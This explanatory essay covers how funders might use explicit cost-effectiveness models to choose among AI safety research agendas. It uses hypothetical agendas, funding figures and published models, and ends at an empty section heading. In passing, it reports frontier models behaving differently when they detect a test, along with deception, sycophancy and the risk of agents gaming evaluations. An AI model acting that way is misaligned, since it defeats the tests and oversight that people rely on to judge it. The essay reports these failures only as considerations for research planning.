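# When explicit quantitative models should decide which AI safety research to fund

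## The choice among research agendas and how it is made now

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because people lose control of them. The field includes many research agendas, each with its own problem, methods and route to reducing risk. Money, skilled people and computing power that go to one agenda cannot go to another, so philanthropic funders, AI companies, governments and individual researchers have to choose among them. They rely mostly on expert judgement and sometimes also use a rough calculation, but people in the field disagree about how much such calculations should count.

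The agendas fall into a few loose families:

- Alignment research looks for ways to train a model so that it has the goals and behaviour its developers intend.
- Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computations, to find out how it arrives at its outputs.
- Control research designs monitoring and restrictions that would limit the damage from a model with bad goals.
- Evaluation research builds tests of what a model can do and what it tends to do.
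- Theory and formal verification seek mathematical accounts of safe behaviour, or proofs that a system meets a written specification.
- Misuse and security research works on safeguards that survive tampering and on protecting models from theft.
- Governance and resilience research asks what rules, incident reporting and defences a society needs when some failures happen anyway.

Funders rarely compare whole families of agendas. They compare individual agendas, often from different families. For example, two hypothetical agendas, A and B, might compete for the same budget. Agenda A is modest and well supported by evidence. Its researchers improve a method that already works, and earlier results give a fair idea of what another year would bring. Agenda B is speculative and ambitious, with a small chance of solving a much larger part of the problem. Because both agendas are hypothetical, any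 numbers given for them are stipulated.

### Money, people and compute

The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which draws mainly on the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, which it published in September 2026, reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building (training people and starting organisations) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August alone. The organisation treats these dollars as only a proxy for impact. It expects to keep turning down good proposals in favour of its most important bets, so it still has to rank them despite the growth in funding.

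More funding may follow. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes, as Stan reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). The projection depended on stock-market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic has since listed, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. This money rises and falls with the value of AI companies. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how exposed safety funding would be if those valuations fell by, say, 80%.

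These decisions increasingly cover computing power as well. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to ask for larger compute budgets, and some AI companies give compute directly to researchers. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered outside researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for the company's model-training service. Inside AI companies, managers decide how many researchers and how much compute to assign to safety, and outsiders see little of this. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) uses the volume of publications as a guide, which is imperfect because companies need not publish what they learn. Researchers also choose which agenda to work on, though salaries and grants influence that choice.

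### The grantmaker's job

In March 2026, a former Coefficient Giving grantmaker estimated that only 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate AI safety grants for a living, or perhaps 70 to 90 counting advisers and programme leaders. The grantmaker spent twenty minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it. The range may already be too low, because Manifund, a platform for public grantmaking, later counted 119 people who work on grants at Coefficient Giving, 43 of them on AI-focused teams, although some of the 43 may not investigate grants themselves.

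In the familiar case, someone applies for a grant. The grantmaker reads the proposal, talks to the applicant and outside experts, reviews the track record and budget, and writes a recommendation for a colleague to approve. The grantmaker may also change the terms along the way, for example by proposing more money for one strand of the work and less for another, or by tying the second half of the grant to milestones.

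However, Mendel (2025), in *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, describes most of the job on Coefficient Giving's technical team as work on proposals that nobody has sent yet: writing requests for proposals, pitching agendas to researchers, and steering applicants towards more ambitious plans. A grantmaker may also decide that an organisation ought to exist, look for a founder and help that person start it. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* advertises a training placement with the same team, which includes writing up possible projects by importance, neglectedness and tractability. These are, roughly, the size of the problem, the shortage of people working on it, and the progress that extra effort would bring.

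Grantmakers therefore partly create the list of options they choose from, which limits what any ranking can do. A spreadsheet may rank twenty applications correctly but omit a project that the grantmaker could have helped create that month. Funders also duplicate much of the groundwork. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, about a public database of funding opportunities, says that each funder independently reconstructs the same map of the field.

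### Expected, marginal and counterfactual value

Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value times its probability. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of producing 100 units of benefit, an 85% chance of producing nothing, and a 5% chance of causing 20 units of harm, perhaps by helping someone build a dangerous capability. Its expected value is 0.10 × 100 + 0.85 × 0 + 0.05 × (−20) = 9 units. The project will never yield exactly 9 units, but the figure is useful for comparing it with other projects with uncertain outcomes.

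Marginal value is the good done by the next dollar or researcher, as opposed to the average so far. Suppose a team turned its first $1 million into 30 units of benefit and would turn a second million into 10. A less impressive team that could turn its next million into 15 would be the better one to fund, despite the first team's record. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund makes the same point in *Our grantmaking process*, noting that a researcher who does good work with $100,000 might have no productive use for millions.

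A grant's counterfactual value is the good it does minus the good that would have happened anyway. If a grant pays for work worth 20 units, and there was a 60% chance that another funder would have paid for the same work, the counterfactual value is 20 − 0.6 × 20 = 8 units. (A fuller estimate would add any good the other funder's money does elsewhere.) Without a grant, research often still happens, but later. Global health staff at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) assume that a research grant brings a technology forward, usually by two to seven years, and they credit the grant only for those years.

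### Explicit models and heuristic judgement

An explicit model is an estimate with its inputs and formula written down so that others can change them. A back-of-the-envelope calculation is an explicit model that has few inputs and takes minutes or hours to make.

The same Open Philanthropy staff published one for a trial of a cheap statin as an additional treatment for tuberculosis. They started from 5.5 million patients who might benefit, and assumed that 60% would take the drug and that it would cut their mortality by 0.6 percentage points, which would avert almost 20,000 deaths a year. At 27 years of healthy life per death and $100,000 per healthy year, one year of the drug's use would be worth about $54 billion. They then assumed the grant would speed up adoption by one year, gave the trials a 40% chance of success, and put the whole programme's cost at $7 million. The estimated return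 was roughly 3,000 times the cost, compared with a funding bar (the lowest estimated value per dollar at which a funder still makes a grant) of slightly above 2,000.

More than a year later, the staff thought that a 30% chance of success and a three-year speedup would have been better inputs than 40% and one year. Together, these changes more than double the estimated return (0.3 × 3 = 0.9, compared with 0.4 × 1 = 0.4), though the staff also expected a longer wait before wide adoption, which offsets some of the increase.

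Grantmakers who use heuristic judgement decide without a formula, relying on experience and simple rules such as backing people with a strong record, preferring neglected problems and avoiding projects that could backfire. Other people can't change one input to see how the decision would change. But a grantmaker's judgement can account for doubts about a team's leadership that would be awkward to enter in a spreadsheet.

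Most decisions mix the two. The Open Philanthropy staff weigh leadership, track record and the chance of benefits they have not thought of alongside their calculations. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors on AI safety, also uses cost-effectiveness estimates, as one of its staff explained in a 2025 online discussion, *Is there an AI safety GiveWell?*. People disagree about how to combine them. Some favor sequence thinking, which means accepting the result of one chained model, and others favor cluster thinking, which means weighing several perspectives and capping the influence of an uncertain one.

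### Why the choice is hard

The tuberculosis calculation uses years of healthy life, a unit that most global health funders accept. AI safety has no similarly accepted unit. Funders ultimately care about something like basis points of risk, or hundredths of a percentage point in the probability of catastrophe, but nobody can observe these. Quality-adjusted research years, which weight each year of research by the researcher's ability and the work's relevance, are easier to count, but funders have to guess how much each one reduces risk.

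Abramovitch and Austin (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried to build a common unit for AI safety videos, where data are plentiful. They multiplied the minutes people spent watching a channel by weights for the quality of the audience, the fidelity of the message and its agreement with the funder's values, then divided by cost. Good channels scored 150 to 300 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar. The audience weight is subjective and normally lies between 0.1 and 100, so it alone can change a result a thousandfold. They chose video partly because its output is easier to assess than that of technical research, and they acknowledged that they had measured average cost-effectiveness, while a funder would want the marginal figure. Viewer-minutes also wouldn't help a funder compare agendas A and B. A's researchers might report how many more failures their method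 catches, B's might report half of a proof, and there is no accepted way to convert one into the other.

Funders of AI safety research get slow feedback on their grants, or none. A drug trial can eventually show whether fewer patients die, but no trial can measure whether an interpretability grant made a catastrophe less likely, so funders judge grants by papers, careers and later funding. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* argues that a few successes can prove the worth of its regranting programme. It cites an organisation that Manifund helped to start in 2023, which later merged into the recipient of Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant. This is decent evidence that the early grantmakers could spot a team other funders would come to like. It is much weaker evidence about whether their support reduced risk, because the later funder had no better feedback than the earlier ones, and because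 Manifund picked the example while raising money. Lightcone Commons, a platform that pays evaluators to advise donors, concedes that there are very few reliable proxies for the quality of a grant, and even fewer that applicants would find hard to game.

An AI catastrophe would also happen at most once, so funders cannot compare outcomes with and without a grant. The funder of a malaria programme that runs in thousands of villages can compare those that had bed nets with those that did not. Suppose an AI safety agenda lowers the probability of catastrophe from 10% to 9%. If no catastrophe happens, that was the likely outcome even without the agenda, and if one does happen, the agenda may still have been worth funding.

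The inputs to these estimates also change. One contributor to the GiveWell discussion, who worked at GiveWell and then on AI safety at Open Philanthropy, pointed out that a study on which GiveWell relied took eight years from start to publication, whereas an agenda such as mechanistic interpretability can go in and out of fashion within a few. Some frontier models now behave differently when they detect a test, which lowers the value of conventional evaluations and raises that of tests a model cannot detect. The head of Coefficient Giving's AI grantmaking now expects transformative AI sooner than before. An estimate for agenda B that allows ten years for the work is of little use to a funder who thinks transformative AI may be three years away.

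### The complaint about missing estimates

Abramovitch and Austin object that cost-effectiveness calculations are still rare in AI safety, even though much of the money in effective altruism, a movement that set out to compare charities by results, has moved there. They hold up GiveWell as the example to follow, a charity evaluator that publishes its spreadsheets so that donors can enter their own numbers. Coefficient Giving relies heavily on GiveWell's work in global health and has committed a total of $4.5 billion to its recommendations over three years (Reid 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*). AI safety has no comparable public evaluator.

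*Is there an AI safety GiveWell?* includes several reasons for the lack of published estimates. An analyst would have to make up many of the inputs, readers would disagree about them, and the result would change substantially with each revision. The field is small and close-knit, so publishing criticism strains relationships. Large funders will get their money whether or not they publish. Only the first reason bears on whether estimates are worth making, rather than just on whether to publish them, and the contributor who gave it still thought that people in the field underrate estimates.

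Funders also have a more practical reply, that grantmakers' time is the scarce resource. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its impact, and Mendel reports that when a candidate turns down a grantmaking job there, the most likely result is one fewer grantmaker. According to Mendel, the technical team went from $40 million in grants in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025, with three grant investigators. That is about $47 million per investigator in 2025, or about $23,000 per working hour. At that rate, an investigator who spends a week on an elaborate model delays more than $900,000 of other grants.

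That matters for a small grant, but it is a weak objection to spending an hour on a calculation for a large one. If the hour has a 1% chance of redirecting $20 million to something twice as good, its expected value is about $200,000 of grantmaking, more than eight times what it displaces. Lack of time also doesn't explain why funders keep private the estimates they have already made, although preparing one for outside readers takes hours and some of the inputs will have come from grantees in confidence.

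## Writing down an estimate for a research agenda

A funder can make a first estimate for agendas A and B in about an hour. The steps are to define the comparison, choose a unit, write out the causal chain, give each input a range, run a simulation, and report the result with its spread.

### Fixing the comparison

A funder can estimate how much good the next $10 million would do if it went to agenda A, beyond what A's researchers and everyone else will achieve without it, and then make the same estimate for agenda B. "Is interpretability worth funding?" has no numerical answer because it specifies neither an amount of money nor an alternative use for it.

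Both estimates should be of marginal value, which an average can overstate. *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* started from a 10% chance that alignment researchers avert a disaster and divided it by the expected number of people in the field. A commenter objected that a newcomer should expect to add less than this average, because 500 people probably have much more than half the chance of success that 1,000 would have.

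### Choosing a unit

The choice of unit alone can decide the ranking. Suppose a scientist costs $500,000 a year, including equipment and overheads. (All the numbers for A and B are hypothetical.) Then $10 million buys 20 research years for either agenda, and a funder who counts research years ranks them equally. If A's steady improvements produce 40 papers and B's work produces three, a funder who counts papers prefers A. With the inputs below, a funder who counts basis points of risk reduction prefers B.

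Papers are easy to count, but the count is a poor guide to value. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice had two committees review the same submissions. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that a second run of the process would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. They add that AI systems can now generate papers cheaply, so a developer can submit many and mention only the acceptances.

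Research years are a better measure of effort, and a funder can check them against payrolls. But they don't measure whether the research succeeds or whether anyone uses it. Basis points cover both, though estimating them requires more guesses. The extra guesses are worth making when choosing between two different agendas, since the agendas differ mostly in what happens after the researchers are hired.

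### The causal chain

The simplest chain for an agenda has five factors:

risk removed = P(catastrophe) × share from the failure mode addressed × P(extra money yields a result that would not otherwise exist) × P(adoption) × fraction of that failure mode removed

Each factor is conditional on the earlier steps having gone as described. P(adoption) is the probability that AI developers use the result, given that the researchers have produced it. The third factor accounts for counterfactual value. A's 5% could combine a 50% chance that the money produces a real improvement with a 10% chance that nobody else would have produced it in time (0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05). B's 1%, by contrast, is low because B will probably fail.

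With a catastrophe probability of 10%, the two estimates are:

- A: 10% × 20% × 5% × 50% × 10% = 0.005%, or 0.5 basis points. At $10 million, that is $20 million per basis point.
- B: 10% × 60% × 1% × 50% × 80% = 0.024%, or 2.4 basis points. At $10 million, that is about $4.2 million per basis point.

B looks 4.8 times better. It is one-fifth as likely as A to yield a new result, but it addresses three times as much of the risk and would remove eight times as large a fraction of it (3 × 8 ÷ 5 = 4.8). Research years cannot stand in for basis points here, because a research year removes 0.025 basis points under A and 0.12 under B.

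A chain this short probably omits some steps and treats related inputs as independent, and either error could be larger than the gap between A and B.

### Ranges and simulation

Five single numbers conceal how little anyone knows about some of them. The next step is therefore to replace each one with a range that the funder thinks has a 90% chance of containing the right value. Here are stipulated ranges for A and B:

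| Input | A: estimate (90% range) | B: estimate (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe | 10% (2.5–25%) | 10% (2.5–25%) |
| Share from the failure mode addressed | 20% (10–36%) | 60% (42–82%) |
| Extra money yields a new result | 5% (2–10%) | 1% (0.03–4%) |
| Adoption | 50% (32–73%) | 50% (32–73%) |
| Fraction of the failure mode removed | 10% (4–20%) | 80% (68–94%) |

The estimate of B's chance of a new result has by far the widest range. A's researchers have a record to extrapolate from, but a guess of 1% for B could easily be ten times too high.

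A simulation draws one value for each input, multiplies them, records the product and repeats this thousands of times. Squiggle, a programming language for such estimates, lets an analyst type a range where a spreadsheet would have a single number. The probability of catastrophe is the same for both agendas, so the program should draw it once per run and use it for both.

Suppose each input has a lognormal distribution (bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale) whose mean is the estimate in the table. The average result is still 0.5 basis points for A and 2.4 for B, because the mean of a product of independent inputs is the product of their means. A simulation also shows the spread. A's median is about 0.27 basis points, with a 90% range of 0.04 to 1.7, and B's is about 0.58, with a range of 0.04 to 9.3. B beats A in about two thirds of the runs. The best tenth of B's runs account for about two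 thirds of its average, so its 4.8-fold advantage depends heavily on a few very good outcomes. B's estimate is also much noisier than A's, so a funder should correct for noise before relying on that advantage.

The way the funder averages the runs can reverse the ranking. The cost per basis point should be the agenda's cost divided by the average risk it removes, which gives the $20 million and $4.2 million above. Calculating a cost per basis point for each run and then averaging gives about $67 million for A and $72 million for B. Runs in which an agenda achieves almost nothing have enormous costs per basis point, and they dominate that average.

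People also disagree about which average to report. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates argues that the arithmetic mean is misleading when multiplying conditional probabilities whose uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. He simulated the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI and reported a geometric mean of 1.6%, which is much closer to a typical run than the arithmetic mean is. A reply questions whether that spread of possible worlds implies that 1.6% is the correct probability of catastrophe.

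For a funder who maximises expected value, that inference fails. Suppose the true risk is equally likely to be 1% or 20%. The chance of a catastrophe is then the arithmetic mean, 10.5%, and not the geometric mean, 4.5%. Bates is right that a mean alone hides the spread, which is a reason to print the median and the range beside it. For A and B, the report might read "B averages 2.4 basis points per $10 million and A averages 0.5, but B's median is only about twice A's, and A does better in a third of the runs."

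### When the value of the future cancels

People who disagree about how much the long-run future matters can still agree on how A and B compare. Let V be the value that a catastrophe would destroy. Funding A is worth 0.00005 × V and funding B is worth 0.00024 × V, so B is worth 4.8 times as much as A whatever V is. A funder who counts only the 8 billion people alive today gets the same ratio as one who also counts trillions of descendants.

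The probability of catastrophe also cancels when comparing A and B, as long as the other inputs don't depend on it. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* objects to the heavy reliance on such forecasts in AI safety. Published estimates differ greatly. In *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, Hazem (2026) collected estimates of 0.38% from expert forecasters in a tournament, 3% from specialists in the same tournament, and a median of 5% from a survey of AI researchers. The objection is serious when comparing AI safety with other causes, but much less so when choosing between A and B. Replacing 10% with Bates's 1.6% raises the cost per basis point to $125 million for A and $26 million for B, but B is still 4.8 times as cost-effective.

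V does not cancel when the agendas affect different outcomes. Suppose B reduced the chance of a disaster from which civilisation would recover, and the funder thought this disaster a tenth as bad as the catastrophe A addresses. B's 2.4 basis points would then be worth 0.24 of A's, and A would be about twice as cost-effective. The ranking now depends on the funder's judgement of how bad each outcome is, which neither the research record nor a simulation can measure.

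Hazem's own calculation, for example, compares a career in AI safety with donations to GiveWell's recommended charities, which save lives now, so it depends on how many people an AI catastrophe would affect. Hazem used about 90 billion, which includes future generations but discounts them for the risk of extinction from other causes. By this estimate, the career was equivalent to $13.6 million in donations. Counting only the 8 billion people alive now would cut that to about $1.2 million.

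Hazem also used 0.75% as the probability of catastrophe and attributed that figure to Samotsvety, a forecasting group. A member of the group pointed out that its estimate was 25%, and Hazem now endorses the result only as an illustration of sceptical assumptions. Anyone who writes down an estimate should record the source of every input so that readers can find such mistakes.

Comparing causes requires a common unit for their different outcomes. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, built a tool that expresses outcomes in global health, animal welfare and existential risk reduction as changes in total welfare across individuals. The tool shows which judgements the comparison requires, but users must make those judgements themselves by entering their own values for the inputs.

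### An early model of marginal value

The idea of estimating what extra resources for AI safety would achieve goes back at least to the mid-2010s, when the Global Priorities Project, a group in Oxford, proposed a model of marginal cost-effectiveness. The Future of Life Institute's *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety* records a recommended grant of $119,670 for the work, led by Owen Cotton-Barratt. The model was to account for diminishing returns to extra work and for uncertainty about when human-level AI would arrive, what design it would have and whether better systems would soon replace it.

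Much of the planned project was parameter estimation. The researchers would take probabilities for AI timelines from existing work, ask experts about other inputs, and combine everything into one joint probability distribution. They would also measure "near-sightedness", the tendency to be better at solving problems that are close at hand, by checking how well people had predicted solutions to earlier challenges. Near-sightedness matters for a choice like A against B because work aimed at distant systems may address the wrong problem. People can also do some of that work later, but they can't postpone work on near-term problems in the same way.

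The project's researchers also tried simpler models. Max Dalton, a colleague of Cotton-Barratt's, built one of how money and people produce progress on a safety problem. The Future of Life Institute's *Optimizing AI Safety Research* reports that the model suited technical work better than strategy work because technical projects have clearer feedback. This points to a risk with explicit models in general. An agenda that is easy to model can look better than one that is hard to model simply because the calculation includes more of its benefits.

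*How much does work in AI safety help the world* describes an interactive calculator on the Global Priorities Project's website. The user estimated the total existential risk from AI, the size of the safety field by the time risky systems exist, and the percentage of bad scenarios that a field twice that size would avert. Suppose the risk is 10%, the field will have 10,000 people, and doubling it would avert 5% of the bad scenarios. Dividing the averted risk evenly among the 10,000 extra people gives 0.10 × 0.05 ÷ 10,000, or a one in two million chance per person of averting a catastrophe.

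The calculator's makers called the method crude and expected its answers to be correct to within a few orders of magnitude. One reader complained that the method replaced one confusing quantity with two others. Another thought early researchers would contribute more per person than late ones, because adding people at the end does not speed up every kind of work. The makers guessed this would change the answer by less than a factor of ten. Breaking the question into parts helped, since most people have a better idea of the size of a research field than of their own chance of saving the world. But the effect of doubling the field was still a guess, and years later Hazem found no empirical estimate of it.

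### The Center for AI Safety's models

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published models that avoid this guess by stopping at research years. They cover field-building programmes, which train researchers or draw them towards safety. A quality-adjusted research year is a year of work (40 hours a week for 50 weeks) that meets all of these conditions:

- A research scientist does the work, is of average ability for the machine-learning research community, and is at peak productivity.
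- The topic is as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which is about keeping models reliable when someone designs inputs to fool them.
- The work happens now, and the researcher stays in the AI profession.

Work that differs from this standard counts for more or less than a year. For each participant in a programme, the formula is:

research years = scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫ (labour × relevance × productivity × time discount × probability of staying in AI) dt

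The integral runs over 60 years. The analyst computes it with and without the programme, takes the difference, multiplies by the number of participants and divides by cost. In the simplest published example, a $200,000 programme supports ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and working for 58 years. The programme moves them from irrelevant topics to adversarial robustness, so each yields an expected 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 research years. Together they yield 11.6 research years, or 58 per $1 million.

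Scientist-equivalence is the number of hours of a research scientist's work that the analysts would trade for one hour of another kind of researcher's. A professor counts as 10 scientists, and an engineer or a doctoral student as 0.1. They set the average ability of participants in the student programmes close to 1, but assumed that a directly funded scientist would be ten times as able as the community average.

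Relevance varies more. Compared with work on adversarial robustness, work on trojans (hidden behaviours planted in a model and set off by a trigger) counts for 10 times as much, and work on making models averse to seeking power counts for 100 times as much. Some topics count for nothing. The analysts estimated how a programme changed its participants' topics by asking practitioners and adjusting their answers for consistency, a method they said was not robust. They noted that switching between two plausible views of relevance could change a programme's estimated impact a thousandfold.

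The analysts also assumed that research loses 20% of its value with each year of delay. They argued that new research topics often grow exponentially, so early contributors have unusual influence. At that rate, one research year today is worth about six in eight years' time. Someone who thinks the best safety research needs more advanced models might instead value each later year 20% more, which would make one research year today worth only 0.23 in eight years' time. Discounting, together with lower productivity and people leaving the field, cut the estimates for student programmes by factors of about 20 to 70. It changed the rankings much less, because the student programmes all produce researchers at roughly the same time.

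The estimates for real programmes range from 4.7 to 29,000 research years per $1 million. The table also includes a hypothetical grant to a scientist for comparison:

| Programme | Cost | Extra quality-adjusted research years | Per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship (ten days for high-school students) | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer safety course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
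| Scientist funded for a year of trojan research | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| University student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Trojan detection prize | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| NeurIPS safety workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| NeurIPS safety social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

The scientist's 84 research years come from one calendar year of work. Multiplying ten for ability by ten for relevance gives 100, and small deductions for time and productivity reduce that to 84. The figure therefore depends almost entirely on the judgements of ability and relevance.

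The social, an informal conference event, ranks first mainly because it cost about $15 per attendee. A reader who checked the code found that each attendee accounted for about half a research year in the model, which the reader thought was surprisingly large for one event. Even if the figure is right, a funder could not spend $1 million on socials and expect 29,000 research years, because only so many researchers would come. The workshop scaled better in the analysts' own results, and they did not conclude that the Center should stop running workshops and prizes.

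The analysts said they intended the models to support strategic decisions, not determine them. Many inputs were quick guesses, and the Atlas Fellowship's organisers were too busy to check the ones for their programme. The models also give no value to the work of politicians or lobbyists. The models are still useful for comparing similar programmes, such as two student courses, because the doubtful weights are nearly the same for both. They help less in comparing A with B, because the relevance weight would have to account for every difference between the agendas. To match the chain estimate, someone would have to give B 4.8 times A's relevance, and they could justify that number only by working through the chain.

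### Dickens's model of aligning AI to animals

Michael Dickens, who writes about how to prioritise causes, used an explicit model to compare two kinds of alignment work. One is general alignment, which he defines as getting a superintelligent AI to achieve any goal at all without killing everyone. The other is making sure that an aligned AI also treats animals well. His model assumes that a dollar produces less progress on a problem that costs more to solve, and that work for animals helps only if someone solves general alignment and the resulting AI would not have been good for animals without that work.

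Dickens chose these inputs himself:

- General alignment has a 12% chance of being solved, which he derived from guesses about its cost and future spending.
- An aligned AI has a 70% chance of being good for animals by default.
- Alignment to animals is 3 to 30 times cheaper to solve than general alignment.
- Each dollar spent on the animal problem now leads to between 1 and 10 dollars' worth of work, by attracting people to a new field. General alignment gets no such multiplier.

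A dollar then buys 1.7 times as much progress on the animal problem as on general alignment, with a 90% range of 0.22 to 5.1. As a rough check, if the two ranges are lognormal, their means are about 12 and 4, and 0.12 × 0.30 × 12 × 4 is about 1.7. The ratio doesn't depend on the absolute cost of solving alignment, which Dickens put anywhere from $1 billion to $1 trillion.

Comparing progress on two problems shows which work is more valuable only if the problems matter equally, so Dickens added a second comparison that counts only benefits to animals. On that measure, work on the animal problem is 2.7 times as valuable as work on general alignment, with a range of 0.34 to 7.9. General alignment also helps animals, because an aligned AI may be good for them by default. But this comparison leaves out its benefits to humans and so understates its total value. A funder who cares about both humans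 and animals would still have to decide how much their futures are worth, because the value of the future does not cancel out here.

The model also omits digital minds, treats misaligned AI as neither good nor bad for animals, and does not distinguish between approaches to alignment, some of which may be much better for animals than others. The model treats its inputs as independent, although Dickens's doubts about current alignment methods influenced more than one of them. Setting the field-building multiplier to 1 is alone enough to reverse the result, making general alignment 1.5 times better for animals. Dickens concluded that the choice was close, and took the model as weak evidence that the animal work is not dramatically more cost-effective. That is a reasonable use of the estimate, because a large advantage in either direction was possible before the calculation.

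### The price of a research year

All these estimates depend on the cost of research, which AI systems that do research are changing. A quality-adjusted research year is 2,000 hours of work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) paid their human researchers $150 an hour, or $300,000 for 2,000 hours. Their automated researcher cost about $4 an hour in model fees, or $8,000 for the same hours, excluding computing hardware. An earlier experiment by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, cost about $22 an hour including computing, or $44,000 for 2,000 hours.

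The quality of this cheap work depends on the problem. Wen and colleagues asked nine agents to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels, and measured how much of the performance gap between the two models each method closed. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning known methods and closed 23% of the gap. The agents closed 97% within five days, for about $18,000. But when the researchers tried one of the agents' best methods on a production model, they found no improvement beyond noise.

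Chen and colleagues had agents work on ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat the best human ones on all seven of the failures for which human researchers had proposed methods. The comparison favours the agents, because they could test and revise their methods while each human submitted an untested idea, and because the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* adds that the agents mostly refined methods from the existing literature, and that some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark.

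Agents have done much worse on open-ended questions. Kirgis and colleagues gave them the research questions from two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents completed all the engineering, but the papers' original authors firmly rejected both results. The agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of their budget for model fees unspent. These are only two cases, and stronger models have appeared since, but the contrast with the benchmark tasks is large.

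The price is also changing quickly. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how much computing a model needs to match the best human expert when both design experiments for a separate coding agent to run. The best model was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts and cost about a thirtieth as much per run. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of the models' final results relative to the experts' has doubled only about every 15 months. The tasks were easy to check, so the figures apply better to work like A's than to work like B's.

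Cheap agents don't necessarily make A a better buy, even though its researchers improve a method whose results they can measure, because the agents are cheap for everyone. Suppose the agents raise from 50% to 90% the chance that A's money produces an improvement, but halve the chance that nobody else would have produced it, from 10% to 5%. The third factor in A's chain becomes 0.9 × 0.05 = 4.5%, slightly below the original 5%. B's researchers would save on engineering, but they would still need people to choose the approach and to recognise when it had failed.

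Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to move from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can optimise without gaming them. A funder pricing research in 2026 should therefore estimate separately how much of an agenda's work agents can do and how much still needs scarce human judgement. An average price per research year would overstate the cost of A's next experiment and understate the cost of B's next idea.

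## Deciding how much weight one model gets: sequence and cluster thinking

The chain estimate puts agenda B well ahead of agenda A, at 2.4 basis points of risk per $10 million compared with 0.5. But a funder usually knows other things, such as what experts think of the two teams and how ambitious projects tend to turn out. *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*, a 2014 GiveWell post by co-founder Holden Karnofsky, describes two ways of combining such evidence.

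### The two styles

Someone who uses sequence thinking bases a decision on a single model. They break the decision into key questions, make their best guess at each, and accept whatever conclusion the guesses imply. The reasoning has the form "A, and B, and C; therefore X".

Someone who uses cluster thinking looks at the decision from several perspectives, notes which choice each one supports, and weighs those conclusions against each other, allowing for how uncertain each is. A perspective can be an elaborate model or a crude comparison, such as noticing that a plan resembles others that went badly.

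Cluster thinking also limits how much weight an uncertain perspective gets, however large an effect it implies. Karnofsky gives the example of a shaky argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty. A cluster thinker gives it no more weight than a shaky argument that animal welfare is 10 times as promising. He explained in a later comment that a very uncertain argument can matter only a little, a moderately certain one can matter a lot if the stakes are high, and a highly certain one can settle the decision.

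The cap depends on how robust a conclusion is, meaning how likely it is to survive more information and a better model. A precise estimate may not be robust. In *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, Karnofsky (2014) compares two ways to win $100. The first pays if a fair coin lands heads. The second is an investment that pays if a business goes public. The investor knows little about the business, guesses a 60% chance and lowers it to 50% to be careful. Both have an expected value of $50, but an hour of research could easily change the estimate for the business and would not change the one for the coin.

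Karnofsky associates cluster thinking with "regression to normality", which means that the stranger an argument's practical implications, the more robust the argument must be before anyone acts on it. A cluster thinker can weigh "conventional wisdom is correct" as one perspective among several.

Sequence and cluster thinking can use the same expected-value calculations and the same outside evidence, but they weigh them differently, so the distinction is not between expected value and intuition. Karnofsky compares a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus with one that does basic research towards space colonisation. A sequence thinker estimates the lives saved per dollar by each, then halves the vaccination estimate once for weak evidence and again for doubts about the organisation. They cut the space estimate successively by 95% because it is speculative, 75% for doubts about the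 organisation, 80% because experts prefer vaccination, and another 95% because charities like the vaccination one have a better record.

These cuts leave a quarter of the vaccination estimate and one part in 8,000 of the space estimate. The space charity still wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times as high as the vaccination charity's, which is easy to reach when the outcome is worth trillions of lives. A cluster thinker given the same facts chooses vaccination. They treat the space calculation as one weak argument for the space charity, and the organisation's quality, expert opinion and the record of similar charities as more certain arguments for the vaccination charity.

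### Agendas A and B in each style

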